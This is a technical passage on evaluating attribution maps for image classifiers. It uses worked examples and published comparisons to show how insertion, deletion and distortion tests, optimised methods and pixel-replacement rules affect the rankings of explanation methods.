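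The choice between insertion and deletion can reverse a ranking, even when both use the same replacement rule and there is no sampling error. Take the function

f(x1, x2, x3) = max(0.6 · x3, x1 · x2)

at the input (1, 1, 1), where its value is 1, and replace removed variables with zeros. There are two routes to a positive output. The variable x3 alone gives 0.6, while x1 and x2 together give 1. We compare three orderings: A ranks the variables 3, 1, 2, B ranks them 1, 2, 3, and C ranks them 1, 3, 2. The averages in the table cover one and two components, since all orderings agree at zero and three.

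| Ordering | Keep first one | Keep first two | Insertion mean | Remove first one | Remove first two | Deletion mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (3, 1, 2) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B = (1, 2, 3) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C = (1, 3, 2) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Random | 0.2 | 0.733 | 0.467 | 0.733 | 0.2 | 0.467 |

A has the best mean on insertion and C has the best mean on deletion, where lower is better, but each does worse than chance on the other measure. Only B starts with {1, 2}, the smallest set that preserves the full output, and it comes second on insertion and last on deletion.

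Insertion measures sufficiency, or how much of the output a set produces on its own. The quickest way to a high score is to complete one route, and x3 completes a route alone. Deletion measures necessity, or how much the output depends on a set. Bringing the score down to zero requires breaking every route, which C does by removing x1 and x3. The variable x3 is sufficient for an output of 0.6 but unnecessary for the full output of 1. Similarly, in a photograph of two dogs, one dog's head might be enough for the class "dog". An ordering that restores it first would do well on insertion, but deletion would have to obscure parts of both dogs to lower the score.

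Many papers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get one number. Møller and colleagues and *Learn to Rank* do this, and Walker and colleagues recommend it for MAS to balance the two tests. In this example, the difference is 0.1 for A, 0 for C and for chance, and −0.1 for B. B comes last even though it is the only ordering that starts with the smallest sufficient pair. A reader who wants a relevant set should look at insertion or distortion on its own.

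Even within one direction, the ranking depends on the summary statistic. Average distortion is 0.08 for A, 0.25 for B, 0.29 for C and 0.207 for a random ordering. B is better than random by mean score but worse by average distortion, because squaring gives more weight to its complete failure at one component. The ranking also depends on the number of removals included in AOPC. After one removal, AOPC is 0.2 for B and 0 for A, but after two it is 0.27 for B and 0.33 for A.

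The curves of A and B also cross, since A is ahead with one component kept and B with two. Curves can cross with trained networks too. In the pixel-flipping experiment in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, the curve for Integrated Gradients fell by far the fastest at first and then flattened out. One photograph of a dog lost most of its score after 10% of the pixels were removed, although it looked almost intact. The review treats this as an adversarial example, a small change that misleads the classifier, and reports that occlusion and LRP did not produce such cases. A steep initial fall may therefore have more than one cause.

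*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) shows how the area under the curve can hide the fact that two methods' curves cross. Occlusion maps gave steeper insertion and deletion curves at first, but the paper's own masks had the better area in both tests. Someone who wants a short explanation might still reasonably choose occlusion. Published comparisons should include the curves as well as the areas.

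### When one ordering is best at every rate

Crossing curves would matter less if some ordering were best at every rate, because we could then treat it as the common target. Møller and colleagues state a condition under which such an ordering exists. Let T_n be the set of n components that gives the highest score when we keep it and replace the rest. The condition, which they call monotonicity, is that each best set contains the previous one:

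T_1 ⊂ T_2 ⊂ … ⊂ T_d.

If the best sets are nested in this way, we can build an ordering by starting with the member of T_1, then adding the new member of T_2, and so on. Its first n components are T_n, so it has the highest possible score at every count and therefore the largest insertion area. Any other ordering with the same area must also be best at every count, because it couldn't offset a lower score at one count by exceeding the best score at another. So when the best sets are nested, maximising the area gives an optimal set of every size.

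The condition holds for additive models, where each component contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. We then sort the components by contribution, and the same ordering is also best for deletion. Wang and Wang argue that pixel flipping implicitly assumes this kind of independence, which deep networks don't have.

The max function violates the nesting condition for insertion because its best single variable, x3, is not in its best pair, {x1, x2}. The ordering with the largest insertion area, A, scores only 0.6 with two variables, while B scores 1. For deletion, however, ordering C is best at every step, with the lowest possible score after one removal (0.6) and after two (0). A function can therefore satisfy the nesting condition for deletion without satisfying it for insertion.

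This distinction affects how to read another result from Møller and colleagues, who state that the insertion area equals one minus the deletion area if both tests use the same replacement rule. That would make one of the tests redundant. Their text describes deletion as removing components in order of decreasing relevance, but their formula keeps the d − i top-ranked components after i removals, so it removes the least relevant ones first. It also records the loss in score. This version of deletion uses the same images as insertion in reverse order, so the identity holds apart from a negligible difference at the endpoints. The identity doesn't apply to RISE's deletion test, which removes the most relevant components first. For ordering A, one minus the insertion mean is 0.4, but the deletion mean in the table is 0.5.

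Møller and colleagues call the nesting condition "arguably unrealistic" for many real models. They also argue that anyone who presents a single map implicitly assumes nesting, because otherwise each rate would need its own map. That claim is slightly too strong, since a single map can also be an acknowledged compromise between rates, as A is in the example.

There is some evidence on how far the condition fails for trained networks. In their 2021 paper, Macdonald and colleagues computed separate maps for different rates on MNIST. The maps for higher rates mostly added pixels to those already chosen at lower rates, as would happen if the sets were approximately nested. Each map had low distortion at the rate it was optimised for and higher distortion than necessary at other rates. An average of the maps came close to the lower envelope of the individual curves. However, these maps come from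 a heuristic, so they can't show whether the truly optimal sets are nested. The higher distortion at other rates doesn't show that the optimal sets aren't nested, because optimising a map for 100 pixels does little to make it rank the remaining 684 well.

### The 2019 comparison

Macdonald and colleagues ran an early comparison using the distortion version of the test in 2019, when they introduced RDE. They compared two variants of RDE with LRP, Deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP), sensitivity analysis (the plain gradient method), SmoothGrad, Guided Backprop, SHAP and LIME. One RDE variant ignored correlations between the signals inside the network when approximating their spread, and the other kept a simplified form of those correlations.

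They used a small convolutional network for MNIST, with 99% accuracy, and a VGG-16 network for STL-10, with 93.5% accuracy. They took 50 random images from each test set, five per class, and averaged over 512 random signals per image on MNIST and 64 on STL-10. They drew RDE's replacement values from a normal distribution fitted to the training data and tuned RDE's settings on a single image from each dataset.

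On MNIST, distortion fell fastest for RDE. On STL-10, RDE kept this lead at low rates but not at every rate. Macdonald and colleagues attribute this to the method's design, which gives high scores to a few components and doesn't try to rank the rest.

They conclude that RDE "captures the smallest set of relevant components". The experiment supports only the narrower claim that, on average and at low rates, RDE's sets were smaller than those of seven other methods at the same distortion. A test that measures distortion also favours RDE, because RDE minimises distortion directly.

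The 2021 follow-up used the same classifiers and the same numbers of images and draws. All the RDE variants again did better than the other methods, most clearly at low rates. On MNIST, the best result came from the variant that minimises the average distortion over all rates, which is the quantity the test measures. This variant was too large to run on STL-10. Each image has 150,528 components, counting the three colour channels separately, and the method uses a matrix with one row and one column per component, or about 22.7 billion entries. Macdonald and colleagues instead combined maps for selected rates. The resulting curves did not improve steadily between rates of 30% and 70%, which they attribute to having optimised only for rates up to about 33%.

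## Putting the methods on equal terms

A comparison can be unfair even if every map goes through the same ordering test. The maps may explain different outputs, use negative scores differently or have different resolutions. Some methods may also have had more tuning than others, and in the extreme case a method's developers have optimised it for the test itself.

### The output each map explains

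All the maps should explain the same model output. In the two-class example from the previous section, the "dog" logit is 3·x1 + 2·x2, the "cat" logit is 3·x1 + 1 and the input is (1, 1). The gradient of the dog logit is (3, 2), so plain saliency ranks x1 first. The gradient of the dog softmax score is about (0, 0.39), because x1 raises both logits equally, so the same method now ranks x2 first. If one software library explains logits by default and another explains probabilities, the maps may differ because of those defaults rather than the methods being compared.

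When the classifier makes a mistake, a map can explain either the predicted class or the true one. *Learn to Rank* reports both for nine methods, including its own, AHA. One measure multiplies the image by the map, rescaled from 0 to 1, and records the average percentage drop in the score. On ViT-B/32, a transformer that processes images in patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the perturbation method ViT-CX had the smallest drop for the predicted class, at 9.3%. Its drop increased to 13.7% for the true class, placing it fifth, while every other method's drop shrank slightly. ViT-CX also fell from sixth to eighth on insertion minus deletion. One possible reason is that its maps change less with the requested class.

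The predicted class is the natural choice for explaining a decision, and the true class helps show why the classifier failed to predict it. A comparison can include both if it reports their results separately.

### Signs and colour channels

We can sort signed maps, which contain negative as well as positive scores, by value or by absolute value, and the two orderings can be very different. Suppose a classifier's logit is 7·A + B − 2·C − 3·D, where A, B, C and D are pixels that all equal 1, and removing a pixel sets it to 0. The logit is then 3, and a correct map gives the pixels scores of 7, 1, −2 and −3. Both orderings put A first, but the other three follow as B, C, D when sorted by value and as D, C, B when sorted by absolute value.

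| Sorted by | Order | Logit with 1, 2, 3 pixels kept | Mean logit | Distortion with 1, 2, 3 pixels kept | Mean distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | A, B, C, D | 7, 8, 6 | 7 | 8, 12.5, 4.5 | 8.33 |
| Absolute value | A, D, C, B | 7, 4, 2 | 4.33 | 8, 0.5, 0.5 | 3 |

Whether to sort by value or by absolute value depends on the test. Sorting by value gives the better insertion result because it puts all the evidence for the class first, while sorting by absolute value gives the better distortion because reproducing a logit of 3 also requires some of the evidence against the class.

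Sign conventions matter when comparing RDE with methods such as LRP. RDE's scores run from 0 to 1 and indicate how much of a pixel to keep, so a pixel with strong evidence against the class can score high. In an LRP map, the same pixel has a negative score and comes last if we sort by value. Macdonald and colleagues warned in 2019 that signed and unsigned maps need careful handling, but they sorted each map by its relevance scores. If they used signed values, their distortion test put the signed methods at a disadvantage. Testing each signed map sorted by absolute value as well would show how much of RDE's lead depends on the convention.

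The sign of a plain gradient has a different meaning. A negative gradient at a black pixel means that brightening the pixel would lower the score, so its darkness supports the class, as in the empty background around the handwritten 2 in the *VeriX* experiment. Sorting by value would put such a pixel near the end of the ranking, so absolute values make more sense for plain saliency. If it isn't clear which convention suits a method, we can try both on a separate set of images and use the better one in the comparison. The same choice comes up in tests that retrain the classifier.

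Colour images also have three scores per pixel if a method scores each channel separately. Macdonald and colleagues computed their RDE maps for STL-10 this way and averaged over the channels only for display. Grad-CAM gives one score per position, so if the test removes channels individually, the three channels of every pixel tie, and breaking the ties at random produces pixels with odd colours. Removing whole pixels avoids this, but requires a rule for combining the three scores. A pixel with channel scores of 5, −5 and 0 has a sum of 0 and a largest absolute score of 5, while a pixel with scores of 1, 1 and 1 has a sum of 3 and a largest absolute score of 1, so the two rules rank these pixels in opposite orders. For signed contributions, the sum is the better choice because it equals the change in an additive model's score when we remove all three channels together.

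### Sparse maps and methods that return a set

Ties are a bigger problem if a map is sparse. Suppose only 3,000 of 50,176 pixels have a score above zero. After the first 6% of pixels, the test restores pixels in random order, so 94% of the curve reflects how we break ties. The area under the whole curve is then a poor measure of the 3,000 pixels that the method selected. A fairer comparison of short explanations stops at the rate where the sparsest map runs out of positive scores.

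Macdonald and colleagues broke ties at random. Møller and colleagues instead define their rankings with "some deterministic rule", which is harmless only if the rule is unrelated to the picture's layout.

Some methods select a set of features without ranking them. Smooth Pixel Mask searches for a region of a given size that preserves the output, and Møller and colleagues fixed that size at 10% of the image. They still computed full insertion and deletion curves for it, though it was only meant to do well at one point on each curve, and they acknowledge that this may bias the comparison. To compare it fairly, we can take the top 10% of every other map and evaluate all the sets at that size.

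A set method can also produce an ordering if we run it at several sizes. In multi-rate RDE (MR-RDE), Macdonald and colleagues compute a map at each of several rates, with a hard limit on the sum of the scores, and average the maps. Pixels that appear at every rate therefore score higher than those that appear only at the largest. On STL-10 they used 15 limits between 2,000 and 50,000 components. The averaged map had lower distortion than the original RDE at every rate, including the high rates where the original was weak. MR-RDE also used a different optimisation algorithm, so the extra rates may not explain the whole improvement.

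### Resolution

On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, Grad-CAM often starts from a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each covering 1,024 pixels, while a gradient map has a separate score for every pixel. At a rate of 1%, or about 500 pixels, the test uses only half a cell of the Grad-CAM map, and which half depends on how the software enlarged the grid. With smooth interpolation, the order within a cell comes from the scores of neighbouring cells and adds no information about the classifier.

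Grad-CAM removes a compact block of pixels, while the gradient map removes scattered dots, and a classifier may react to the dots themselves. This is how random masking could beat Grad-CAM in Wang and Wang's deletion test.

We can reduce both problems by ranking larger units. For instance, we can divide the image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, average each map within each patch and rank the patches. The gradient map loses its fine detail, but both methods now remove the same shapes. Superpixels, which are irregular segments that follow edges in the image, work similarly but vary in size. A segment of 900 pixels that each score 1 has a higher sum but a lower average than a segment of 100 pixels that each score 5. With superpixels, the test should therefore measure the rate in pixels and rank segments by their average, which is the relevance gained per pixel kept.

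Fine detail can also be a real advantage, so it helps to compare methods at more than one resolution. *Learn to Rank* attributes part of AHA's success to its pixel-level maps, since most competing methods for transformers score whole patches. If AHA kept its lead with patches as the unit, it would also be better at choosing regions; otherwise, its advantage would come from drawing sharper boundaries.

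The best resolution may depend on the classifier. Møller and colleagues compared nine methods on VGG16, ResNet50, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt and a transformer. RISE, which produces smooth maps, came first on VGG16 and second on ResNet50 but only seventh on ConvNeXt. They hypothesize that smoothness helps on the older convolutional networks and hurts on networks that divide the image into patches. A comparison on VGG16 alone would have made RISE look much better than it does across all four networks.

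### The layer of the network

A method's resolution depends partly on the layer we apply it to. We usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer and Integrated Gradients to the pixels, but we can apply either method to other layers. To apply Integrated Gradients to a hidden layer, we treat that layer's activations as the input, compute a score for each activation, sum the scores at each position and enlarge the resulting map to the size of the image.

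In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) evaluate methods at different layers in this way and call the scheme ML-Att. They also find that Integrated Gradients performs well when its maps are smoothed. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compares methods at the input, a middle layer and the final layer of VGG19 and ResNet152. Both papers use test images that limit which regions can affect the output.

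The choice of layer can account for the whole difference between two methods. Many networks average each feature map over all positions just before the final classification step. The score depends only on these averages, so every position in a feature map has the same gradient. Grad-CAM weights a feature map by its average gradient, while its variant HiResCAM uses the separate gradient at each position. The two must therefore give the same map on the last layer of such a network. In *Learn to Rank*, both have an insertion area of 0.6267 and a deletion area of 0.2748 on ConvNeXt.

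A ResNet averages its last feature maps and then applies a linear layer, so both steps are linear. Integrated Gradients, applied to those feature maps with zero activations as the reference, therefore gives the same map as Grad-CAM, apart from the negative scores that Grad-CAM discards. So a study that compares Grad-CAM at the last feature maps of a ResNet with Integrated Gradients at the pixels mostly compares two layers rather than two ways of assigning credit.

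Comparing methods at the same layer isolates the effect of the scoring rule, while comparing each method at its usual layer shows which complete procedure works better. A cell in the last layer can draw on a large part of the image, but the enlarged map shows only the cell's own position, so the last layer isn't automatically the fairest choice for every method.

### Tuning, training and repeated runs

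In 2019, Macdonald and colleagues tuned RDE by trying a grid of settings on one image per dataset. They used this search to set the weight of the penalty on the number of relevant pixels to 0.5 for MNIST and 0.05 for STL-10. They name the software they used for the other methods but describe no search for those methods' settings. One image is too little to overfit much, but RDE may still have had an advantage because LIME and SmoothGrad also have settings that affect their maps.

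Trying more settings improves the best measured result even if the settings make no difference. Suppose 20 settings of a method are equally good and each measured area has an independent random error of 0.01. The best of the 20 will look about 0.019 better than it is. Using the same images for every setting makes the errors similar, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. We should therefore try the same number of settings for each method, on images that the final comparison doesn't use.

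Methods that train their own explanation network need further checks. Møller and colleagues trained theirs, called Ra-NEM, on 10,000 images from the same collection as the 1,000 test images, with no overlap between the two sets. This training gives Ra-NEM information about typical images that Integrated Gradients and RISE don't have. The advantage is legitimate if users will have such data too.

Training also varies from run to run. The main result for Ra-NEM on ResNet50 is 0.607, measured as insertion area minus deletion area. Five repeated runs with the same procedure scored between 0.581 and 0.602, averaging 0.591. RISE scored 0.568, so Ra-NEM leads by 0.039 in the main result and by 0.023 on the average of the repeats. The difference from RISE was not significant at the paper's threshold of p < 0.001.

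A comparison can even mix scores from different classifiers. Møller and colleagues tested whether FORgrad, a filter that removes high-frequency noise from gradients, narrows the gap between the gradient methods and Ra-NEM. They label the comparison as ResNet50, and Ra-NEM's score of 0.607 comes from that network. But the scores for the unfiltered gradient methods are identical to the averages over four classifiers that the paper reports elsewhere. If the filtered scores are also averages, they should be compared with Ra-NEM's average of 0.494, which would reduce its lead over filtered Integrated Gradients from 0.200 to 0.087.

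### Orderings built to win the test

Several methods optimise the quantity that an ordering test measures. Ord-RDE, the variant of RDE with the best distortion on MNIST, minimises the average distortion over all rates. Macdonald and colleagues write an ordering of d pixels as a permutation matrix Π, with a row for each pixel and a column for each rank. An entry is 1 if the pixel has that rank and 0 otherwise. If p_k is a list of k ones followed by zeros, Π·p_k marks the first k pixels, and the aim is to minimise

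1/(d − 1) · Σ D(Π·p_k), summed over k = 1, …, d − 1.

Since there are far too many orderings to try, Ord-RDE also allows fractions. In a doubly stochastic matrix, no entry is negative and every row and column adds up to 1, so a pixel can be half in first place and half in second. The distortion now changes smoothly with the matrix, and the Frank-Wolfe algorithm can improve it step by step:

1. Draw 40 values of k at random and estimate the gradient of the average distortion.
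2. Find the permutation matrix V that would lower the distortion most if the gradient stayed the same everywhere.
3. Move Π part of the way towards V, with steps that shrink in proportion to 1/√(t + 1) at step t.
4. Repeat up to 2,000 times.

Moving part of the way from one doubly stochastic matrix to another gives a matrix that is also doubly stochastic, so the algorithm stays within the permitted set. At the end, averaging Π·p_k over all k gives each pixel a score from 0 for last place to 1 for first. With three pixels, a pixel split equally between first and second place scores 0.75.

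Step 2 takes time proportional to d³, and STL-10 images have 192 times as many components as MNIST images, so it would take about seven million times as long, in addition to the memory problem mentioned earlier. Ord-RDE also isn't guaranteed to find the best ordering. Versions that used every rate at each step, instead of 40 random ones, had higher distortion at rates between about 20% and 80%, so those versions, at least, missed better orderings.

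Ra-NEM trains a network to produce the map in one pass. The network takes the classifier's internal signals as input and outputs a score for every pixel. During training, Møller and colleagues add random noise to the scores, keep the top k pixels for a random k, and replace the others with zeros, noise or a blurred copy. They then adjust the network to raise the probability of the originally predicted class. Choosing the top k pixels has no useful gradient, so they use the gradient of a smooth approximation.

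The training images always keep the highest-ranked pixels, so training on them optimises insertion under three replacement rules but doesn't directly optimise a deletion test that removes those pixels first. The table gives the insertion area (with blur) minus the deletion area (with zeros).

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | RISE, 0.568 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | NEMt, 0.440 |
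| ViT | 0.506 | Integrated Gradients, 0.456 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | RISE, 0.532 |

NEMt is an earlier method from the same family that learns a set rather than a ranking. Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers and fifth on VGG16. Only its win on ConvNeXt was significant against every competitor at p < 0.001.

AHA, the method in *Learn to Rank*, trains a network to raise the insertion area and lower the deletion area. At each training step, it picks a new grid size between 7 by 7 and 28 by 28 and averages the map within each region of the grid. To rank the regions, it builds a matrix that compares each region's score with each possible rank, adds noise, and repeatedly rescales the rows and columns to produce a doubly stochastic matrix like the one in Ord-RDE. The sum of the first k rows is a soft mask for the top k regions, and AHA uses these masks to compute the two areas at 16 steps along the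 curve. Training took about 4.5 hours on four GPUs for one transformer. AHA can also refine the map for a new image with a few more training steps on that image.

The table compares AHA with two other methods on the transformer ViT-B/16. TIS measures the output on subsets of the transformer's patches. Metric-Driven Attributions (MDA) searches for the best patch ordering for each image separately, so it too optimises for the test.

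| Test | AHA | AHA with three refinement steps | TIS | MDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 images, average of black, grey and blur | 0.473 | 0.527 | 0.496 | 0.456 |
| MDA's own protocol, 5,000 images | 0.716 | 0.756 | 0.565 | 0.624 |
| ROAD, the same 5,000 images | 0.555 | not reported | 0.543 | 0.498 |

The first two rows show insertion minus deletion. ROAD fills removed regions by noisy interpolation, and its row shows the result of removing the least relevant regions first minus the result of removing the most relevant first. MDA beats TIS under MDA's own protocol, which uses blur for insertion and black for deletion, but loses to TIS in the other two tests.

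### Whether an optimised win counts

If we define relevance by the test, optimising for the test is legitimate. Someone who wants the smallest set of pixels that preserves the score under a stated replacement rule should use a method that searches for such a set, and low distortion is then direct evidence that the method succeeded. Møller and colleagues argue similarly that the best possible curve has the highest accuracy at every number of pixels. Optimising the curve therefore generalises the common aim of balancing an explanation's accuracy against its complexity.

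Most users, however, want to know which parts of the original image led to the decision. An ordering test gives only indirect evidence of this because the classifier runs on altered images. A method can score better by finding relevant pixels or by exploiting how the classifier reacts to the alterations. *Learn to Rank* acknowledges that insertion and deletion are "proxy measures of explanation quality", which depend on the replacement image.

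The design of AHA supports this second view. AHA ranks regions during training because a network optimised on single pixels could exploit fine patterns to which the classifier is vulnerable. If the test defined relevance, anything that improved the areas would count as relevant, and there would be no need to avoid such patterns. We could reply that the components are regions by definition, but then the definition has to include the grid as well as the replacement rule.

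A high score is weak evidence that a map reveals anything particular to one classifier. An AHA network trained for ViT-B/32 scored 0.650 on ViT-B/16, against 0.715 for the version trained for ViT-B/16. It also beat MDA, which scored 0.624 after optimising its maps for ViT-B/16 itself. Much of a good score can therefore come from features of the picture that both classifiers use, which isn't an error if both rely on the same objects.

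Some evidence also favours AHA. Its developers retrained a ViT-B/16 on photographs with a small white circle added to every picture of sunglasses. An AHA network trained for the original classifier first highlighted the usual features of the object, but the refinement steps moved its maps towards the circle. In this case, optimising the test uncovered a real shortcut.

For an optimised method, a loss is often more informative than a win, because a win under the training conditions mainly shows that the optimisation worked. Ra-NEM came fifth on VGG16, which proves that better orderings exist than the ones its network learned. Similarly, TIS beat AHA without refinement on 50,000 images, even though only AHA had trained on the test.

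### Held-out replacement rules and a reference ordering

We can check whether an optimised method does well only on the test it was optimised for by scoring it with replacement rules that weren't used to build it. Møller and colleagues compared noise, zeros and blur on ConvNeXt, and Ra-NEM beat RISE and Integrated Gradients under each rule. Its lead over RISE was 0.199 with zeros but only 0.063 with blur. Since Ra-NEM was trained with all three rules, these results don't show how it would perform under a new one.

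Another of their experiments comes closer. A version of Ra-NEM trained on noise alone and tested with blur and zeros scored 0.465, compared with 0.468 for the version trained on all three rules and 0.440 for NEMt. The lead on ConvNeXt therefore doesn't seem to come from training on the test's own replacements. But the lead over NEMt is only slightly larger than the spread between repeated runs on ResNet50, so a few more runs would make the result more convincing.

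The ROAD row in the earlier table is a similar check for AHA and MDA, neither of which was built on that kind of interpolation. AHA stayed first, but its lead over TIS fell from 0.151 to 0.012. ROAD may have a different scale, so the size of the fall is hard to interpret. MDA's drop from second to third on the same images is clearer. But MDA leads AHA by 0.497 to 0.471 on Magnitude Aligned Scoring, the test from the previous section that also uses the size of the scores. Some researchers helped develop both MDA and that test.

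Whichever view we take of optimised methods, their orderings are useful as a reference. For the distortion test, we can express another method's result as the share of the distance it covers between a random ordering and the best ordering found:

share = (D_random − D_method) / (D_random − D_reference).

If the average distortion is 0.20 for a random ordering, 0.08 for LRP and 0.05 for the optimised ordering, LRP achieves 80% of the optimised ordering's improvement over random. This share is easier to interpret than 0.08 alone, but the reference isn't the true optimum. On VGG16, RISE would score above 100% on the corresponding scale for insertion and deletion if Ra-NEM were the reference. A better reference is therefore the best ordering that any method found for each image, measured again with new random replacements. Finding better orderings later would lower all the shares, but the ranking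 of the methods would stay the same as long as we compute the shares from average distortions.

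## Choosing what replaces a removed pixel

A method that its developers optimised under one replacement rule may outperform others under that rule but not under another. Results for methods that nobody optimised for a test can depend on the rule just as much, so a fair comparison requires researchers to justify their choice of rule.

### Why no replacement is neutral

Most image classifiers accept only complete images of a fixed size, so we have to replace a removed pixel with another value, which also affects the classifier's output. A weak replacement, such as a slight blur, leaves much of the information in place, so the score may stay high even if the pixels mattered. A strong replacement, such as noise, removes the information but produces an image unlike the training data. If the score then falls, we don't know whether the missing content or the noise caused the drop.

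Inferring a removed feature from the others can hide its relevance, while replacing it at random can create inputs unlike the training data. Suppose two binary features, x1 and x2, are equal in every training example, the classifier computes f(x1, x2) = x1, and the input is (1, 1). If we remove x1 and infer its value from x2, we put back a 1 and the output stays the same. {x2} is then a relevant set with zero distortion, although f ignores x2. If we instead replace x1 with a random bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, the output changes half the time, as it should for the only feature that f uses. But half of the altered inputs are then (0, 1), which never occurs in training. Here we know the formula for f, so this does no harm, but a trained network's response to such an input may be arbitrary because no training example constrained it.

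*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) describes the two principled options for replacing removed pixels. A conditional rule draws the missing values from their distribution given the pixels we keep. A marginal rule draws them from their overall distribution, regardless of the pixels we keep.

### Six kinds of replacement

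| Replacement | What may remain of the original | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | The outline of the removed area | Flat areas with sharp edges |
| Noise | The outline of the removed area | Fine texture that is rare in photographs |
| Blur | Average colours and coarse shapes | Borders between sharp and soft areas |
| Patches from other images | Little beyond the outline | Real content that may support another class |
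| Classical inpainting | Colours continued from the surroundings | Smears across large gaps |
| Diffusion inpainting | Whatever the surroundings imply | Realistic content that the generator invented |

If we replace removed pixels with a constant colour, the result depends on the colour. Painting a black cat black changes few of its pixels, so a deletion test with black would give little credit to a map that correctly highlights the cat. A blank image isn't necessarily neutral either. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) gave a ResNet50 images made entirely of replacement values, and it confidently predicted a class for most of the replacement rules. When an insertion curve starts from such an image, evidence for some class is already present.

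The outline of the removed area matters because it can reveal the object. If a precise map marks exactly the pixels of a cat and we paint them grey, a cat-shaped silhouette remains. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, the paper that introduced ROAD, reports that information leaking through the shape of the removed area strongly affects the results.

Patches from other photographs avoid artificial colours and textures, but they can clash with the rest of the picture. When Blücher and colleagues filled the gaps with the corresponding parts of random training images, the classifier's confidence fell steeply. They explain that each patch is natural by itself, but the mixture prevents the classifier from using what remains of the original.

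Diffusion inpainting fills the gap using a generative model trained to produce realistic images, so that the fill fits the surroundings. Picard and colleagues object to it with a well-known example, a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct map ranks the snow first, so deletion removes it first. Because snow fits the rest of the picture, the generator puts it back, so the score barely changes and the correct map gets a bad result. In another of their examples, one map selected scattered pixels and another selected a structured region, but the generator restored the same content in both cases and the deletion scores were identical. Insertion has a related problem. If we keep only a dog's ear, the generator may draw the rest of the dog, and the score would then partly reflect what the generator learned about dogs in training.

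Some transformers don't need replacement pixels, because they process an image as a list of patches and can run on a shorter list. Blücher and colleagues compared dropping patches with diffusion inpainting on one such transformer. The two procedures produced similar scores and similar signals inside the network, which they take as an argument for diffusion. However, this measure removes patches at random, which usually leaves some of the snow in a snowy image. Results could still differ when all the snow is removed, because inpainting might restore it and dropping patches can't.

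### A linear model is enough to change the winner

The dependence on the rule occurs even in a simple linear model such as f(x) = x1 + 3·x2. At the input (0.9, 0.2), the score is 1.5. Plain saliency gives the weights, 1 and 3, so it ranks x2 first. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, which gives 0.9 and 0.6, so it ranks x1 first. Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero also gives 0.9 and 0.6.

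If we replace a feature with zero, the score falls by 0.9 for x1 and by 0.6 for x2, so gradient × input has the better ordering. If we instead add noise with mean zero and variance σ² to the feature, the score changes by the weight times the noise, and the expected squared change is σ² for x1 and 9σ² for x2. Saliency would therefore have the better ordering under a distortion test. The table adds three more replacement rules and lists the value for x1 first, then x2.

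| Rule | Expected fall in score | Expected squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with 0 | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.81, 0.36 |
| Replace with 0.5 | 0.4, −0.9 | 0.16, 0.81 |
| Replace with uniform noise on [0, 1] | 0.4, −0.9 | 0.24, 1.56 |
| Add noise with mean 0 | 0, 0 | σ², 9σ² |
| Add uniform noise on [0, 1] | −0.5, −1.5 | 0.33, 3 |

x1 ranks first by fall in score under every rule except zero-mean noise, which leaves the expected score unchanged, so the test can't separate the features. Of these rules, only replacement with zero ranks x1 first by squared change. If the replacement is a constant between 0 and 1, this second ranking switches at 0.375, so even changing from black to mid-grey reverses the winner of a distortion test.

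Picard and colleagues generalise the example to linear models with any number of features. Their first proposition covers replacement with zero. After k removals, the score equals the original score minus the contributions w_i·x_i of the removed features. In the sum of the scores over all d steps, the contribution of the feature at rank r is subtracted d − r + 1 times, so the sum is smallest when the features with the largest contributions are removed first. Any map that ranks features by w_i·x_i achieves this minimum. On a linear model, such maps include gradient × input, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference, occlusion and RISE.

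The second proposition is that saliency and SmoothGrad, which both return the weights of a linear model, give the lowest deletion area when uniform noise on [0, 1] is added. The sign is wrong because this noise has a mean of one half. Disturbing a feature therefore raises the expected score by w_i/2, and the sum of the expected scores is smallest when the features with the smallest weights come first. In the example, disturbing x1 first gives expected scores of 2 and then 3.5, while disturbing x2 first, which is saliency's ordering, gives 3 and then 3.5. Lower scores are better in a deletion test, so saliency gives the worst ordering. The proposition would be correct for noise on [−1, 0], or for zero-mean noise if the test measured squared change and saliency used absolute values.

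The main conclusion still holds after the correction. The best ordering depends only on the weights when noise is added to the pixels, but on the weights times the feature values when pixels are set to zero, so no map can be best under both rules for every input. However, the second proposition doesn't explain the paper's experiments, which replace pixels with uniform noise. The expected fall is then w_i·(x_i − ½), and the best ordering is the one Integrated Gradients gives with a mid-grey reference.

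In these linear cases, a method does well when its own reference matches the test's replacement. Blücher and colleagues measured this effect on a ResNet50 for Shapley values, which require a replacement rule of their own. They used classical inpainting in the test and scored each method by the difference between the insertion and deletion areas. Shapley values scored 0.47 when computed with the same inpainting and 0.40 when computed with the dataset's mean colour, while LRP scored 0.35. Shapley values therefore beat LRP even without the match, but more than half of their 0.12 lead came from using the same rule in both places.

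### How far rankings move on ImageNet

Picard and colleagues test eleven rules for replacing removed pixels. Three fill them with zero, the dataset mean or the dataset median. One uses a random colour, and another uses the image's average colour. Two use uniform or normally distributed noise. Two shuffle the removed pixels, either across the image or within a neighbourhood. The last two scramble either the strength of each spatial frequency or its phase, which determines where edges fall.

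The deletion ranking of more than 15 attribution methods, tested on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50, changed substantially with the rule for replacing removed pixels. Insertion rankings, based on 14,000 explanations, were much more stable. Compared with the ResNet50, a vision transformer tested with nine replacement rules and 6,000 explanations gave equally unstable deletion rankings and less stable insertion rankings.

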